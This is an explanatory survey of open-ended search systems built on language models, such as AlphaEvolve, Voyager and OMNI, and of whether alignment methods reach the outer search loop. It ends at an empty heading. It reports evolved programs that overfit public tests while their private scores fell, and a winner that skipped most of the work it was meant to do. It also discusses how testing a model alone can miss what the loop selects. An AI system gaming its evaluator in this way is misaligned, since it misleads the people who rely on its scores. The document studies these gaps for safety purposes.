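# Open-ended search systems built on language models, and whether alignment methods reach the search loop

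## How open-ended search came to be built on language models

In open-ended search, researchers try to make a computer keep producing new and worthwhile things, such as programs, designs or tasks, without a fixed end goal. The idea developed in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software. The usual example is biological evolution, which has produced new kinds of organisms for billions of years with no final goal. In the past few years, researchers have begun to build such searches around large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. An ordinary program, called the outer loop, selects earlier results, prompts the language model for something new, called a candidate, then tests the candidate and keeps or discards it.

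Unlike open-ended search, most search in engineering works towards a fixed objective. Someone writes a function that scores each candidate, and the algorithm favours changes that raise the score. This suits problems in which better-scoring candidates lie on the way to the best one. When they don't, the score can lead the search away from the best candidate, and researchers call the problem deceptive. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the woven finger trap as an everyday example. The obvious move is to pull the fingers apart, which achieves nothing. Pushing them inwards frees them, though it looks like a step backwards.

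### Novelty, stepping stones and grids

In their main experiment, small evolving neural networks steered a simulated robot through a maze towards a goal. In one version, each robot's score depended on how close to the goal it finished. Some dead ends ran near the goal, so a robot that drove into one scored well, and every route to the real solution began with a drop in score.

In the other version Lehman and Stanley took the goal out of the scoring altogether. This is novelty search: a robot earns its score by finishing somewhere that earlier robots have not. The program keeps an archive of past robots whose behaviour was new when it first appeared, and measures how isolated a newcomer x is by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours μ₁ … μₖ in the archive and the current population:

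ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

On the harder of two mazes, selecting robots by the goal-based score led to a solution in 3 of 40 runs, no better than selecting them at random, which succeeded in 4 of 40. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40. On the easier maze, goal-based search and novelty search always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for goal-based search.

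Stepping stones explain this. They are earlier results that don't look like progress but put the eventual solution within reach. A robot that ends up in a far corner scores poorly if the score is based on distance to the goal. Novelty search rewards the robot for reaching somewhere new, and the next generation builds on its behavior.

Novelty search selects candidates without regard to quality. Quality-diversity algorithms select for quality again, but without returning to a single target. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gives a full description of the best known of these algorithms, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a few features and divides their range into a grid, and the program keeps the best candidate found so far in each cell. In the maze, the grid could cover the floor, and the program would keep the robot that reached each square fastest. (Mouret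 and Clune's own illustration is the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight.) The program starts with some random candidates. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of the candidate there, measures the result, and stores the new candidate if its cell is empty or if it beats the one already there.

A mediocre candidate can therefore survive because nothing better of its type exists yet, and its descendants may turn out to be the best in a distant cell. In novelty search the archive served mainly as a record for measuring newness, but in MAP-Elites it also supplies the parents of all later candidates. MAP-Elites needs many evaluations, which *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) names as its drawback.

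### Novelty that nobody wants

Lehman and Stanley also ran a version of the hard maze with two of the outer walls missing. Robots could then leave the maze and earn novelty by stopping in slightly different places outside it, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search solved this version in 5 out of 100 runs and the goal-based score in 2, not a significant difference. Novelty search had depended partly on the walls, because a robot in a closed maze has few ways to do something new without navigating it.

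*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem for agents that choose their own learning tasks in open worlds. Filtering out tasks that are too hard or already mastered can still leave infinitely many that are learnable but pointless. An agent could spend for ever rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Researchers had tried for years to write formulas for what makes a task interesting. Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as repeated cases of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent that maximises a novelty formula produces many trivial results that differ only superficially.

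For a long time, open-ended search relied on a person to keep it productive. The success of EURISKO, an early 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Simulated worlds that ran without such a person tended to stagnate. In Tierra, where self-copying programs competed for the resources of a virtual computer, parasites evolved and then immunity to parasites, but Lehman and Stanley report that Tierra and its successors all struggled to keep producing anything new.

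### What language models supplied

Language models helped generate candidates as well as judge them. A random change to a working program usually breaks it, which is one reason evolutionary searches needed so many trials. According to Ren and colleagues, earlier self-improving systems had to search through assembly-like code or raw network weights, and natural language drastically narrows that space towards changes that might work. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes the language model as a general mutation operator that takes existing examples and writes variations that make sense.

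The second contribution is an approximate sense of what people find worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues reason that people constantly write about what interests or bores them, and that language models have learned from enormous amounts of this writing, so one can ask a model what is interesting. They call a language model in this role a model of interestingness. It replaces both the formula nobody could write and the person who sat beside EURISKO. However, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that this stand-in may itself be misaligned with human values, in which case the search will accumulate results that are new but uninformative or misleading.

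Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model on its own is not an open-ended system. Their argument follows from their definition of open-endedness, which has since become a common reference point and which Sheth and colleagues also adopt.

### Novel and learnable to an observer

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer watches the results arrive and uses them to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the size of the error that the observer makes when, having seen everything up to time t, it predicts the result at a later time T, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are then:

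- Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnable: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, an observer who stops watching at any point will always find something later that is harder to predict, while one who keeps watching gets better at predicting what is still to come.

Two imaginary televisions illustrate why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. The first displays random static. Once an observer has learned the statistics of the static, nothing on the screen is new. The second switches now and then to an arbitrary new kind of noise. Each switch is surprising, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so there is nothing to learn. The robots on the empty plain were producing roughly what the second television displays, an endless series of new kinds of noise.

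A language model trained on a fixed body of data is not open-ended, because an observer able to model that data will eventually stop being surprised by the output. The model may still seem inexhaustible to a person, because people forget and the data cover more than anyone can remember. Hughes and colleagues conclude that producing new knowledge requires putting the model in a loop with an outside source of evidence, much as science tests hypotheses with experiments.

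The definition leaves open some things that matter for safety. It has no separate term for interestingness. The observer's error measure determines what counts as interesting, so the old problem of specifying what people care about is now part of choosing the observer. The conditions also concern an endless sequence, which no experiment can exhibit, so Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended up to some time horizon. They estimate that AdA, an agent that learned across a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, trained for about a month before novelty levelled off. Neither inequality includes a measure of harm, and an observer could learn to predict a series of increasingly effective poisons. Sheth and colleagues state formally that alignment with human values does not follow from novelty and learnability and needs a separate measure.

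If a system's products become too complex for people to follow, then for human observers the system is no longer learnable and so, by this definition, no longer open-ended. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat understandable output as part of the goal of the research rather than a hindrance to it.

### The common outer loop

Take the MAP-Elites procedure, replace random alteration with a request to a language model, and the result is close to the design that recent systems share:

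1. The outer loop picks one or more earlier candidates from the archive. It may prefer high scorers, or rare types, or choose at random.
2. It places them in a prompt, often with their scores or error messages, and asks a language model for a new candidate.
3. An evaluator scores the new candidate. The evaluator may be a program, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or another model.
4. The outer loop decides whether to keep the candidate, by its score, by its difference from what the archive already holds, or by the verdict of a model of interestingness.
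5. It stores what it keeps, ideally with the lineage, the record of parents and edits that led there, and returns to step 1.

The order of steps varies between systems. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a successor to OMNI, writes its tasks as code. The whole archive is too long for one prompt, so the model sees a small batch of related tasks and then invents a new one. A further query checks that the new task is interestingly different from the most similar tasks in the archive.

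The language model itself usually doesn't change during the search. Ren and colleagues distinguish systems that update the model's weights from those that update the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent. In the best-known open-ended systems, only the archive and whatever the loop builds from it change from one round to the next.

Those systems vary considerably in how open-ended they are. The definition by Hughes and colleagues does not separate them clearly, because it can include a system with a fixed objective. They count AlphaGo, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, as open-ended for human observers because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could then learn from. A simpler test is whether the standard of success stays fixed for the whole run.

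AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, searches for programs that score higher on a fixed evaluator, which a person supplies in advance. It keeps a varied archive, but only to help improve that score. Automated agent design, in which a language model writes whole agent designs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent edits its own code, are more open-ended. Both measure candidates on fixed benchmarks but keep weaker designs as possible stepping stones. The most open-ended of these systems are Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent for which a language model sets one task after another, and OMNI, in which a language model picks the tasks worth learning next. Neither has a final score to reach, but both are limited by the games and simulators they run in, since a game eventually runs out of things to do.

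### The alignment methods in question

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Most of its practical methods took shape around a single language model that answers people. The ones that bear on the outer loop are these:

- Preference training adjusts a model towards the answers that people, or models standing in for people, prefer when they compare alternatives.
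- Constitutional training has the model criticise and revise its own answers against a written list of principles, and then trains it on the results.
- A model judge is a language model that reads the output of an AI system and grades it against stated criteria.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, in order to catch bad intentions or mistakes early.
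- Interpretability research examines the numbers inside a neural network to find out what it represents and why it produces a given output.
- Safety testing before release probes a finished model for dangerous abilities and for ways of getting round its safeguards.

Preference and constitutional training give the model dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. The other methods inspect a model or what it writes. Sheth and colleagues observe that most existing techniques assume a stationary model in a fairly fixed environment, so that developers can do the safety training once and then deploy the model. The outer loop only partly fits that assumption, because the model at its centre may be stationary but everything else changes.

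### Three levels of incentives

The general argument for expecting trouble predates the language-model systems. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels at which a search can be said to have a goal. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including the unstated wish that nobody is harmed. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. The agent incentives are the drives that an agent produced by the search acts on once it can learn for itself.

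In a search towards a fixed objective, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal one. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which pressures will produce something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues treat evolution as if its ideal objective had been beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, which seem unrelated to intelligence, and human intelligence was one of its many products. The agent incentives then drifted from the explicit ones. Hunger and sexual desire once served survival and reproduction fairly well, but in rich countries hunger now contributes to obesity, and contraception separates sex from reproduction.

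Ecoffet and colleagues argue that indirect incentives make open-ended search harder to control. The designer can only set the rules and starting conditions of a system that generates products. A change to those rules has visible effects only after a long sequence of interactions, in which candidates alter the conditions for one another and the accidental order of events has lasting effects. They compare the designer to someone regulating an economy. Tighter control can also limit discovery. A research system in which a central agency dictates every project would be safer in some respects but would discover much less.

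The argument rests on analogies, and they support different conclusions. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, which suggests that people can shape the products of an open-ended process after the fact. But the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest untouched. The authors also say that drift between the levels is not always a loss, because much of what people value in human life exists only because humans do not single-mindedly pursue reproduction. They say they have few confident recommendations and that the evidence does not settle whether one can reconcile creativity with control.

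The argument also applies more strongly to some of the systems described above than to others. AlphaEvolve's explicit incentive is a score written by a person, so any gap between the score and what that person intended is the familiar problem of a badly chosen measure. The indirectness matters more as a system moves towards setting its own tasks.

Language models might make an open-ended search easier to control in two ways. First, a model of interestingness adds something like human judgement to the explicit incentives, which is much less indirect than rewarding survival. Ecoffet and colleagues had already suggested testing whether learned models of human preferences could guide an open-ended search. Second, an agent built on a safety-trained model starts with trained dispositions, so not all its incentives come from the search. But selection acts on whatever the loop produces, whether or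 not the trained dispositions remain intact, and a judge inside the loop adds another score on which candidates are selected. So the question is whether the methods that align a language model also govern what the outer loop around it selects, stores and builds on.

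## The language model as the source of new candidates

Researchers evolved computer programs long before language models existed. In genetic programming, the classic method, handwritten rules turn one program into another, for instance by replacing a random piece of code or swapping pieces between two programs. A rule that swaps two lines applies regardless of what either line does. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) note in *AlphaEvolve* that such handwritten rules are hard to design and may miss what matters in a particular problem.

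Lehman, Gordon and colleagues replaced the handwritten rules with a language model in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), the first clear use of a code model as a mutation operator. They reasoned that a model trained on the successive changes programmers make to their code can propose a change that a person would be likely to make next. In the main experiment, they combined such a model with MAP-Elites to search for Python programs that each built a simulated walking robot. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, although the model had seen none for this type of robot in training. They then trained a second model on these programs, which could output a suitable walker for a given terrain.

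FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2024), applied the idea to open problems. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, drew millions of samples from a small code model, and found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain finite space with no three on a line. FunSearch evolved programs that generate mathematical objects instead of evolving the objects directly. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues explain that this might help because many of the best objects have short descriptions as code, while the many mediocre ones where an ordinary search gets stuck may have none. A search among programs therefore favours simple and regular structures.

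### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It can evolve whole files of code in any programming language, and it needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions.

The user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program and an evaluator, which returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The starting program must run, but it can be very crude. Comments in the code mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program that trains a small neural network to classify images, which the evaluator scores partly on accuracy.

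In each cycle, the outer loop draws programs from the program database, AlphaEvolve's archive, using one as the parent and a few others as inspiration. It writes them into a prompt with their scores. In the illustration, the parent classifies 86.2% of the images correctly and an earlier program 79.6%. The prompt also contains instructions, and the user can add equations or research papers. A language model may write some of the instructions, since AlphaEvolve can evolve its prompts in a separate database.

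The language model replies with edits, each listing lines to find and lines to replace them with. An ordinary program applies the edits to the parent. In the illustration, the edits enlarge the network from three blocks to six and add a penalty on large weights. The 2025 version used two models to propose edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and supplied many candidates, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones.

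The system then tests the new program in stages. A quick small-scale test removes faulty programs, and a candidate reaches the harder tests only if it did well enough on the easier ones. This avoids spending a full evaluation, which can take around 100 hours of computing time, on a weak candidate. If the user wants a quality that is hard to write as a formula, such as simplicity of code, another language model can grade the program on it, and the system uses that grade alongside the other scores.

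Finally, the program and its scores go into the database, which combines ideas from MAP-Elites with islands, which are populations that evolve mostly separately.

For most of the mathematical problems, the evolved program is a procedure that searches for a solution instead of writing one down directly. The evaluator gives it the best solution found so far and a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, and scores it by how much it improves on that solution. Georgiev and colleagues call this search mode. One slow request to the language model then starts a search through millions of possibilities that takes little compute. The final solution often comes from a chain of these procedures, in which early ones make large gains from a poor start and later ones make small refinements.

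### The records and where they stand

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's method, published in 1969, uses 49. Strassen's method is valuable because it can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, and the methods already known to use fewer than 49 multiplications could not be applied this way. AlphaEvolve evolved a numerical search procedure, which then found the new method. Novikov and colleagues print one of the evolved procedures, which took 15 successive edits that changed how the search starts, measures error and adds random noise.

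On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Google also used it to find a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and a faster matrix routine, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

These figures date from May 2025, and several of the mathematical records have since been beaten. Georgiev and colleagues reported that autumn that others had already improved on some of them. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, list a slightly better packing of 26 circles in a square than AlphaEvolve's, and their new formulation of a Fourier analysis problem lowered its bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported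 results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product, generally available through Google Cloud.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and also report the ones where it failed to reach the best known result. In late 2025, with the models of the time, they judged it strongest on problems that needed a combination of standard ideas nobody had taken the time to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

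### What the edits change

Novikov and colleagues tested the loop's contribution by removing parts of it. In one version, the model received the same starting program every time instead of an evolved one. In another, a single small model wrote all the candidates. Both versions did clearly worse than the full system on matrix multiplication. The version without evolution also did worse on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Both the loop and the model therefore contributed, at least on these two problems and in three runs per setting.

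Those tests compare scores but don't show how the edits raised them. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 complete runs in a dataset called EvoTrace. The runs cover four open-source frameworks, five language models and 16 tasks, six mathematical and ten from programming contests. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and the dataset contains 10,672 programs with their prompts, scores and parent programs.

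A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types: changing numerical settings, refining a routine, replacing a core algorithm, adding a component, speeding up the code, fixing a bug, removing code, reorganising code, and adding or dropping an external library. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels agreed well overall (an average κ of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

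Changes to numerical settings were the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to help. An edit that replaced a core algorithm had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score, and one that sped up the code had 1.61 times the odds. Edits involving external libraries had 3.58 times the odds, but there were only 104 of them, and this was the one label on which the model failed the check against a human. Changes to settings were still overrepresented among the edits that set a new best score, as one would expect if a structural change makes an improvement possible and tuning then completes it.

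Much of the editing was repetitive. In the median run, about 30% of added lines restored something an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations before. In one run the search changed a cooling rate, which controls how quickly a search stops accepting worse solutions, from 0.99992 to 0.99988. A few iterations later it restored the old line, then deleted and restored it again. The share of restored lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues describe these lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to their appendix the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments and spacing, so the figure is better read as a measure of repetition in general. Some of this repetition may be sensible, since undoing a failed change also restores old lines.

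Out of 100 iterations, the winning program was typically six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on contest tasks, so most of the candidates were dead ends. These counts include only parent programs, not programs that appeared in a prompt as inspiration, so some of the dead ends may still have contributed ideas.

Pelleriti and colleagues also asked how much of the improvement ordinary tuning could have produced. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, had a language model pick out up to eight numerical constants in each, and adjusted these with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses past trials to choose the next values to test. With 24 trials per program, tuning raised the score of 22 of the 36. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best score from the entire run, and 13 equalled or beat it. In the most extreme case, the search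 had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning one intermediate program gave 0.886.

This suggests that the later part of a mathematical run mostly uses a lot of compute to adjust constants. It is weaker evidence about the earlier part, because the intermediate programs already contained whatever structure the search had found by then.

A separate problem on the contest tasks was overfitting. A search sees its score on a public set of tests, while the contest ranks programs on a private set. In nine of the 30 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues counted, the public score rose while the private score fell. They write that two of the four frameworks overfitted in this way on at least 30% of their problems, although by their own counts three did. On one problem, the OpenEvolve framework gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while the ShinkaEvolve framework lost 1,610 even though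 its public score had risen. Overfitting can happen without any trick in the programs, because selection on a limited set of tests favours whatever happens to work on those tests.

### Evolution against independent sampling

The simplest alternative to an evolutionary loop is to give a model the task description thousands of times and keep the best answer. Researchers usually compare the two methods at an equal number of candidates. This comparison is unfair because the evolutionary loop uses more compute per candidate. Its prompts also contain the parent and other programs from the archive, and these programs grow longer during the run.

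Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They analysed 600 runs of three frameworks on five tasks with the model gpt-5-mini, and drew 8,000 independent programs per task for comparison. An evolved candidate used on average 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample. They then gave both methods the same number of tokens and checked whether the winning programs had skipped any of the work. They found that evolution's largest advantage, which was fivefold, came from a program that scheduled only 3 of 300 database transactions.

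The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling when both use the same number of tokens. Each range covers the three frameworks, and 1.00 means a tie. Oved and colleagues ran only some of the tasks on the other two models.

| Task | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not run |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not run |
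| Planning data transfers between clouds | 0.99–1.05 | not run | 1.53–1.59 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.02–1.04 | not run | 1.15–1.25 |
| Scheduling language-model servers | 1.00 | not run | 1.06–1.15 |

With gpt-5-mini, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. Oved and colleagues conclude that the margin used to justify these systems is often an artefact of the accounting. But a 4% lead is large on a mathematical problem such as circle packing, where AlphaEvolve's record improved on the previous one by less than 0.1%. The comparison also stopped when the pool of samples ran out. By then the evolutionary runs had used only about a fifth of their logged budget and were still improving, so Oved and colleagues treat their margins as lower bounds.

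Gideoni and colleagues compared established systems with two simple methods, independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. In the second, the model generates a batch of programs, then generates another after being given a random few of those that ran without errors. Like an evolutionary loop, this method builds on earlier programs, but it doesn't favour those with higher scores.

They ran both methods and ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, using Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, and the sequential method did so on six. This comparison is limited because they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. On ten problems from the contest collection that Pelleriti and colleagues used, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

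The pattern held when the candidates were scaffolds for answering school math competition questions. Every search method, including independent sampling, at first picked scaffolds that did worse on new questions than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The tests used to pick them were so small and noisy that the winners had mostly been lucky. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing, independent sampling found one about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

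Human choices in the setup often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found the same strong solution in all three runs with its standard prompt, which contains expert advice on packing circles, but in only one of three without that advice. The improved bound on the Fourier problem also came from a change to the setup. AlphaEvolve's search had lowered the bound by only 0.0002. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached the new bound.

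Georgiev and colleagues saw the same thing when they used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets, which are arrangements of points in a finite plane of q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of q log q points of the plane. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, without explaining how. It immediately found much smaller sets and eventually found one that left out about that many.

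### Where building on earlier programs pays

Evolution had its clearest wins on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a given shape so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. It led by 23–28% with gpt-5-mini and by 17–26% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Oved and colleagues suggest that this problem allows a long series of improvements, in which editing a good program keeps producing better results.

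Gideoni and colleagues' results on a version of the same problem fit that explanation. Independent sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356, and the sequential method 0.0365, matching AlphaEvolve's result. So building on earlier programs helped, but choosing them by score wasn't necessary. The extreme case of tuning in EvoTrace was also a Heilbronn problem. Part of what accumulates over the generations may therefore be better constants, which a conventional optimiser could find more efficiently.

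More elaborate systems did beat the simple methods on some tasks. In ten machine-learning competitions, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, only twice, while the sequential method did so six times. ShinkaEvolve clearly beat both simple methods on one of the nine mathematical problems and beat them very slightly on two more. AlphaEvolve's published results remain well ahead on some problems. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while the best simple method reached 438. However, its budget was probably far larger, and its prompts contained more expert knowledge, so one can't credit the search loop with the whole difference.

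How much evolution helps also depends on the model. In planning data transfers, evolution had almost no advantage with gpt-5-mini but an advantage of more than 50% with gemini-2.5-flash. A stronger model could reduce the advantage by writing the winning program at the first attempt, or increase it by making better use of a long history of earlier programs. In Georgiev and colleagues' tests, a cheap model solved a simple problem for a few dollars but couldn't produce the most elaborate Nikodym sets. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included a cheap one, perhaps because the weaker model's odd suggestions added variety.

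### What the model supplies and what the loop adds

When independent sampling does as well as evolution, the winning candidate resembles something the model would have written from the task description alone, given enough attempts. Its strengths and faults then come mostly from the model, together with the user's formulation of the problem and the evaluator. Such output can be close to existing knowledge. In a four-dimensional geometry problem, AlphaEvolve found a set of points that matched a published one except in a three-dimensional part of the space, although the researchers hadn't given it the paper. The model may have remembered the construction or worked it out again.

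In such cases the model's alignment should carry over to the candidates fairly directly. A developer can learn a good deal about what the search will produce by reading samples from the model, but needs to read many of them. Picking the best of 8,000 programs is also a form of optimisation. A program that the model writes once in a thousand attempts is selected if it scores highest, so the model's typical answer is a poor guide to the selected one.

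When edits accumulate over generations, no single request yields the final candidate. Training prepares the model to make a reasonable change to the code in the prompt, but the evaluator selects which changes survive, and the next prompt contains the result. After 15 rounds, the program reflects a series of selections that played no part in the model's training, so the loop has added optimisation of its own. This probably applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine, since part of its gains came from the archive, according to its ablations.

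Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a search had reached a new best score and sent each saved prompt to a model ten more times. The replies almost never reproduced the original program, but at the median they recovered 76% of its score. This suggests that much of the gain came from the programs and scores that the loop had already gathered in the prompt. A safety test that gives the model only the original task leaves out this material, so testers would need prompts saved from late in a run to find out what the model does in the loop.

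The results with gemini-2.5-flash show that how much the loop adds has to be measured for each combination of task and model. A developer can measure it by comparing the loop with independent sampling that uses the same number of tokens. If the loop's candidates score much higher, tests of the model alone cover less of what the system can produce.

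## The language model as judge of what is worth trying

Unlike AlphaEvolve, a loop with no fixed goal has to choose its own next task. Since 2023, several groups have used a language model to make that choice.

### Voyager's curriculum

The most direct method is to ask the model for a task. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) did this in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools without a set goal. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, proposed the tasks, wrote the programs that carried them out and checked the results.

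Each round begins with the automatic curriculum, in which the system prompts GPT-4 for one next task. The prompt sets the overall goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible, and calls for a task that is novel and interesting but not yet too hard. It also lists the agent's inventory, health, surroundings, and completed and failed tasks. An agent in a desert might therefore harvest sand and cactus before looking for iron.

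GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, using as examples the five most relevant programs from the skill library, Voyager's archive of programs that have worked before. When the new program runs, the game reports obstacles (for example, an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots) and the code interpreter reports errors. In the self-verification step, a separate GPT-4 prompt judges from the agent's state whether the task is complete, and suggests a fix if it isn't. GPT-4 gets four rounds to produce a working program. If it succeeds, the program joins the library; otherwise, the task goes on the list of failures and the curriculum proposes another.

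In 160 prompting rounds Voyager collected 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. It made its first iron tool after 21 rounds on average, while AutoGPT, the strongest of those agents, needed 135. Only one of Voyager's three runs reached diamond tools. The comparison agents were general-purpose designs that the researchers had to adapt to Minecraft, so the gap is little evidence of how Voyager would compare with an agent built for the game.

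The ablations by Wang and colleagues, which removed one part at a time, are more informative. With a random curriculum, Voyager found 93% fewer items, because many tasks are impossible when attempted out of order. A curriculum written by hand also did worse than GPT-4's. Without self-verification, Voyager found 73% fewer items. Removing the skill library made less difference early on, but progress later levelled off. In a fresh world, Voyager solved each of four unfamiliar tasks in every attempt, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts but took 26 to 36 rounds.

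So the choice of tasks mattered a great deal, though GPT-4 didn't make that choice alone. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which describes a follow-up system, notes that the curriculum prompt focuses on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. The prompt also forbids tasks such as building a shelter, one of several constraints meant to keep tasks achievable and verifiable. GPT-4 also made mistakes within those limits. The curriculum sometimes asked for a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game, and self-verification once failed to accept spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and current models would presumably make fewer such errors.

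### Learnable and interesting tasks in OMNI

Voyager uses GPT-4 to guess what the agent is ready to learn. In OMNI, Zhang and colleagues measured this instead and used the language model only to judge whether a task was interesting. Their agents were neural networks that learned by trial and error.

The measurement is called learning progress. At intervals the program tests the agent on every task and corrects its success rate for what random actions would achieve. It then keeps two running averages of the corrected rate, one that responds quickly (p_recent) and one that lags behind it (p_gradual). Learning progress is the gap between them:

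LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (0.8p + 0.1)

The function f magnifies changes in low success rates. A gap between 0 and 10% success gives a learning progress of 0.5, while a gap between 80% and 90% gives about 0.015. Because the formula ignores whether success is rising or falling, a task that the agent is forgetting also gets more practice. Tasks that the agent cannot do at all or has fully mastered show no change, so the program rarely selects them.

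This still leaves tasks that are learnable but pointless. To find them, the program takes the task with the highest success rate, labels it interesting, and asks the language model which of the remaining tasks are boring by comparison. It repeats this until every task has a label. It then multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They took 15 tasks that they considered interesting and added 90 numerical repeats ("collect 7 wood") and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They used 1,364 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. In AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented all the tasks during training. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned at a 20% success rate in Crafter and BabyAI and at 60% in AI2-THOR.

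| Environment | Random choice of task | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, though it hardly practised them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with an oracle that labelled tasks by the researchers' own standard, the results barely changed.

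That is a good result for the judge, but the question was easy. The Crafter prompt contained three worked examples that marked repeats of a mastered task as uninteresting, so GPT-3 mostly had to apply a rule it had just been given. The kitchen prompt had no such examples, but the two baselines there drew on randomly generated tasks, most of them too difficult. OMNI's lead may therefore come as much from choosing tasks of sensible difficulty as from choosing interesting ones.

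### Tasks written as code

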